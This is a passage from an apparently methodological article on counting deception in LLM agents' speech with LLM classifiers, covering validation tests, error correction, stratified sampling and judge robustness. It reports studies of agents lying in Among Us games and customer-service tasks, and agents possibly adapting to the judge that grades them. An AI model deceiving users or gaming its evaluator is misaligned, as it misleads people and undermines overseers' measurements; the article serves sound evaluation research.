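Suppose coders A and B label an utterance equivocation, coder C labels it concealment, and the classifier labels it equivocation. With C set aside, the classifier matches both remaining coders and C matches neither, so the classifier scores higher. With A set aside, the classifier and A each match B but not C, so they tie.

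The margin accounts for the higher cost of human annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, so a classifier can pass while being somewhat worse than the experts it replaces.

At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of ten datasets, given a suitable prompt. But results could be very uneven within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about color but struggled with questions about shape, so a study that needs both can't rely on a single pass mark.

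Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible classifier under their test always gives the coders' majority label. A classifier scores worse on items where it is right and most of the coders are wrong. In the earlier example of two classifiers, the test would favor the one that repeats the coders' mistakes.

The basic version of the test also handles unbalanced labels poorly, because it only counts matches. If three coders each label a random 86% of utterances as equivocation, a program that always gives that label wins or ties on more than 99% of items, while each coder does so on about 90%, so the program passes easily. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, which a study like the one on Among Us would need.

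In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) use Krippendorff's alpha instead of plain matches. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the model's label, and compare alpha with and without the replacement. They repeat this on many resampled sets of items. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by no more than a tenth. Different coders can label different items, but each item needs at least three human labels, so the two-coder Among Us sample still has too few.

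Because the allowed loss grows with human disagreement, the test becomes too easy to pass when people hardly agree. In simulations, models that labelled at random began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Liang and colleagues' study of misleading AI answers had ten human labels for each judgment, but its four alphas, from 0.03 to 0.18, are all below 0.2.

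In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed. The number rose to 95 when each model could use the best of up to five prompts, though some of that increase may be due to chance, since choosing the best prompt favors lucky results. No model passed on a dataset about persuasion, where human alpha was 0.31 and the best mixed panel reached 0.18.

One dataset, of small photographs, came with known correct labels, and people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that agreement can track accuracy when coders are nearly always right, but it doesn't carry over to spotting lies, where people do little better than chance. Omar and colleagues say that bias shared by people and models limits every test based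 on human labels, although their test still rejected nearly all of the worse models when they simulated one such bias.

### Blending in with the crowd

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a model's labels are indistinguishable from a person's. They replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini, averaged the resulting alphas and compared that average with the alpha for people alone. The model passes if the test shows that the two values differ by less than a margin in either direction. The margin comes from the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

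| | Film ratings | PolitiFact claims |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, model replacing one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, random labels replacing one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 (passed) | 0.155 (failed) |

(The PolitiFact claims were political statements about COVID-19, which people rated for truthfulness.)

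He and colleagues conclude that models are better substitutes for people on matters of taste than on matters of knowledge. That may be true, but the PolitiFact result is weak evidence for it. The model raised alpha by only 0.002. Failing to show that two figures are equivalent does not show that they differ, and the margin varied widely when the researchers repeated the test. Replacing one person in a group of 43 hardly changes alpha. Even random labels lowered it by just 0.008, and they came closer to passing than the model did, with a p-value of 0.092.

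A pass would also have meant little for fact-checking, because the raters barely agreed on which claims were true (alpha = 0.098). A model that judged the claims correctly should therefore differ from them. PolitiFact's expert verdicts were available and would have been a better standard.

Omar and colleagues point out that an equivalence test also rejects a model that makes labels more consistent. If Gemini really agreed with people 86% of the time while people agreed with each other 73% of the time, that difference could make it fail the equivalence test but would help it on the alternative annotator test. Equivalence suits studies of how opinions vary, but extra consistency is not a defect when counting lies.

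Passing the alternative annotator test supports using the model in place of one more coder from the same pool, on similar material and with the same instructions, but it doesn't justify using the model to count deception. Suppose coders label 20 of 200 utterances as falsification, and a classifier labels 16 of those as equivocation but matches the coders on all the others. It would agree with them on 92% of utterances, which would probably be enough to pass, but it would count only four falsifications instead of 20.

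### Why a 2.2% lie rate could be 10%

A random sample of 50 can easily miss a problem like that. If Gemini's published shares are right, the sample had a 33% chance of containing no falsification (0.978⁵⁰) and a 70% chance of containing no concealment (0.993⁵⁰). To get about 30 examples of each by random sampling, people would have to label roughly 1,400 utterances for falsification and 4,300 for concealment.

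Without enough examples, nobody can tell how many lies the classifier misses. Suppose that 10% of utterances are really falsifications, and that the classifier catches one in five of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of everything else. Out of 10,000 utterances, it would produce these results:

| | Really falsification | Really something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled falsification | 200 | 18 | 218 |
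| Labelled something else | 800 | 8,982 | 9,782 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The measured share of falsification is 2.2%, the same as in the Among Us study, but the true share is more than four times as high because the classifier labelled 800 false statements as something else. The usual checks would still look reassuring, since the classifier correctly judges whether an utterance is falsification 92% of the time, and 92% of the utterances it flags as falsification are.

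No one has published an estimate of what share of falsifications Gemini detects in these games. One in five is a pessimistic guess, but possible if Gemini was given only the dialogue.

### Correcting the count

If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can work backward from the measured share. Call the share of real falsifications that the classifier labels correctly its catch rate, and the share of other utterances that it wrongly labels falsification its false-flag rate. Then

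true share = (measured share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.0218 − 0.002) / (0.20 − 0.002) = 0.10. The next table shows its results for a measured share of 2.2%.

| Catch rate | True share if the false-flag rate is 0.2% | True share if the false-flag rate is 1% |
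|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 6.3% |

With a false-flag rate of 2.2%, the corrected share would be zero, because mistakes alone would account for every flagged utterance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* includes customer-service conversations in which agents had no incentive to lie. For each model reported, the judge flagged lies in at most 2.1% of these conversations. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the judge's false-flag rate in such conversations can't have been much higher than that. When agents had an incentive, the judge flagged lies in about 22% of conversations. A 2% error matters little there, but it could explain nearly all of the falsification reported for Among Us.

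The corrected share is accurate only if the error rates used to calculate it are. If the classifier catches two of ten known falsifications, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 6% to 51%, and the corrected share could be anywhere from 4% to 36%. If it catches 20 of 100, the range for the corrected share narrows to between 7% and 15%. The error rates should also be measured on material similar to what is being counted. A classifier might recognize the scripted alibis in another version of the game much better, or much worse, than lies that agents made up unprompted.

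When there are several categories, researchers replace the two error rates with a confusion matrix, which shows how the classifier labels the utterances that truly belong to each category. In this invented example, each column adds up to 100%.

| | Really equivocation | Really falsification | Really concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled equivocation | 99.6% | 79.5% | 94.8% |
| Labelled falsification | 0.2% | 20% | 0.2% |
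| Labelled concealment | 0.2% | 0.5% | 5% |

The predicted measured share of a label is the sum of each figure in its row times the true share of that column's category. If the true shares are 80% equivocation, 10% falsification and 10% concealment, the measured share of falsification is 0.002 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.002 × 0.10 = 2.2%. The other two rows give 97.1% equivocation and 0.7% concealment. These figures nearly match the published Among Us shares, which are 96.9% equivocation, 2.3% falsification and 0.7% concealment when unclassified output is left out.

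The correction reverses this calculation by treating the three rows as equations and solving them together for the true shares. In matrix notation, m = Mt, so t = M⁻¹m, where m is the measured shares, M the confusion matrix and t the true shares. When a catch rate is low, the estimates are very sensitive to small changes in it. If the classifier catches 4% of concealment instead of 5%, and labels the rest equivocation, the estimate for concealment rises from 10% to about 13%.

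### Choosing which utterances people check

A stratified sample makes better use of the coders' time. The classifier labels every utterance first, and the researchers then draw a fixed number from each category. Here is how that might look for Gemini's labels, with invented human results.

| Gemini's label | Share of full set | Utterances checked | People say falsification | Contribution to the total |
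|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 300 | 26 | 7.90 points |
| Falsification | 2.2% | 100 | 92 | 2.02 points |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 100 | 5 | 0.04 points |
| Missing or unclassified | 6.0% | 100 | 0 | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | 600 | 123 | 9.96 points |

People found falsification in 123 of the 600 utterances, or 20.5%, which is far too high for the full set because the sample contains so many utterances that Gemini had flagged. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying the rate in each row by that row's share of the full set. For example, the 26 out of 300 among the equivocations contribute 0.912 × 8.7% = 7.9 points. The total across all rows is about 10%.

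Nearly all of the uncertainty, about three points either way, comes from the equivocation row. Checking more of the flagged lies would give a better estimate of how often Gemini's lie flags are right, but it would improve the estimate of how many lies there are only slightly. To improve that estimate, people have to read many of the statements that the classifier labels as equivocation.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

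Two newer methods apply the same idea more generally. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the simplest case works like this:

1. The classifier labels every utterance, and 2.2% come out as falsification.
2. People label a random sample of, say, 1,000. They find 100 falsifications where the classifier found 22.
3. The researchers take the difference between the two shares in the sample, 10.0% − 2.2% = 7.8 points.
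4. They add it to the classifier's share in the full set, which gives 2.2% + 7.8% = 10.0%.

A poor classifier makes the machine labels less useful, though it doesn't bias this estimate. If the classifier caught 20 of the 100 falsifications and wrongly flagged two other utterances, the 95% interval would be about 1.7 points either way. The 1,000 human labels alone would have given 1.9 points, so adding more than 30,000 machine labels narrowed the interval by only about 0.2 points on each side. With a classifier that caught 80 of the 100, the interval would shrink to 0.9 points either way. With only 50 human labels and the weaker classifier, it would be nearly eight points either way, too wide to tell a rate of 10% from one close to 2%.

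Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, allows people to check some utterances with a higher probability than others, as long as the researchers know those probabilities. In its simplest form, each utterance gets an adjusted value:

adjusted value = classifier's label + (human label − classifier's label) / probability of being checked

Here a label is 1 for falsification and 0 for anything else, and an utterance that nobody checked keeps the classifier's label. In the stratified sample, people checked about one in 106 of the utterances that Gemini called equivocation. If they decide that one of these is falsification, its adjusted value is 0 + 1 × 106 = 106, because it represents itself and 105 others that nobody checked. They checked about one in 7.7 of the utterances that Gemini called falsification, and if they reject that label, the adjusted value is 1 − 7.7 = −6.7.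 The average adjusted value over the full set is again about 10%.

The adjusted values look odd individually, but researchers can use them in later analyses that a corrected total alone wouldn't allow, such as testing whether lying increases with the number of ejections.

### Corrected toward what?

All of these methods correct for the classifier's deviation from the reference labels, but not for errors in the labels themselves. Suppose coders without a game log recognize only half of the false alibis and never mistake anything else for one. If they label 10% of utterances as falsification, the true share is 20%, but each method's estimates will approach 10%. Adding more labels will only narrow the interval around 10%.

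Disagreement among coders causes a related problem. If one coder labels 10% of the sample as falsification and the other labels 4%, each coder's labels give a different corrected estimate.

Nakamura and colleagues object to the idea behind the correction because such methods usually assume that every text has a single well-defined correct label. They also see little reason to prefer careful human coders to recent models when the models agree with the coders about as well as people agree with each other. They propose treating disagreement among models as a sign that a text is ambiguous, and reporting a range of results to allow for this. In a simple version, if two classifiers agree that 3% of utterances are falsification and disagree about another 6%, the share would be between 3% and 9%.

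That seems reasonable for equivocation. It is riskier for falsification, because the range misses any lie that all of the models overlook.

Nakamura and colleagues also suggest that people review the texts on which the models disagree. Reviewing them is a good way to find gaps in a codebook. But these texts are not a random sample, so researchers who want to use them to correct a count must also check some texts on which the models agree, and record the probability of selecting each kind.

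### Does the result survive a different classifier?

KnownLieBench measured how much its results depended on the judge. It had four other judges regrade stored conversations from three of the agents, then compared the results with GPT-5.1's.

| Judge | Passed the earlier check | Average change in deception rate | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 6.8 points | 16.2 points |
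| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 3.4 points | 10.4 points |
| DeepSeek | No | 6.4 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No | 4.6 points | 14.6 points |

Haiku agreed with people best across the two validation sets, but it changed the measured deception rate the most. This was partly because the researchers' program counted Haiku's unreadable outputs as "no lie". With those outputs excluded, the average change was still 5.4 points, more than for two of the judges that had failed validation. A judge can pass a check on 60 conversations and still give a noticeably different estimate of how common lying is than another approved judge.

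The comparisons were much more consistent across judges. With every judge, agents lied more when instructed to than when they only had an incentive, and trusting customers believed more of the lies and caught fewer. The first difference is very large, with lying rates of about 63% under instruction and 22% with only an incentive, across the 15 models whose conversations the researchers had kept. Smaller differences are less reliable. In Liu and colleagues' study of medical chatbots, two labellers gave statistically significant results in opposite directions.

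A comparison between groups is reliable only if the classifier makes its mistakes at similar rates in both. In the Among Us study, Gemini labelled 1.7% of deceptive utterances in winning games as falsification, and 2.3% in losing games. Suppose the true share was 10% in both, with a false-flag rate of 0.2%. The measured difference would then appear if Gemini caught 15% of the lies in winning games and 21% in losing ones, perhaps because agents that lose tell clumsier lies. (As noted earlier, the mix of deception types did not differ reliably.)

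The second classifier should also have had no part in producing the result. In another experiment, the KnownLieBench researchers trained agents on GPT-5.1's lie labels and then used GPT-5.1 to grade the agents. They list this as a limitation, since the agents might have adapted to how GPT-5.1 judges lies.

### What to report

A study that uses a classifier to count kinds of deception would be much easier to assess if it published the following:

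- **Every pairwise figure.** This means each coder with each other coder, each classifier with each coder, and the classifiers with each other. Each figure needs the number of items, percent agreement, a chance-corrected measure, and the score that a constant answer would get.
- **A table of labels for each pair.** It should show how often each label from one labeller met each label from the other.
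- **The material that coders and classifiers saw.** If a game log exists, the study should say who had it and use it to check factual claims.
- **The sampling plan.** Readers need the number of utterances checked in each category and the weights for turning those results into shares of the full set.
- **The selection process.** The study should say how many models and prompts the researchers tried, and take its final agreement figures from utterances they hadn't used to choose among them.
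- **Raw and corrected shares.** Both should have confidence intervals, and the corrected shares should appear separately for each coder if the coders disagree much.
- **The main results under a second classifier.** These should include the share of each label as well as the comparisons between groups.

For the Among Us data, researchers could use the original 50 utterances to choose the classifier and a new stratified sample of 600 to measure its errors. Three coders would each need 20 hours to label the new sample, at two minutes per utterance to allow time for reading the game log.
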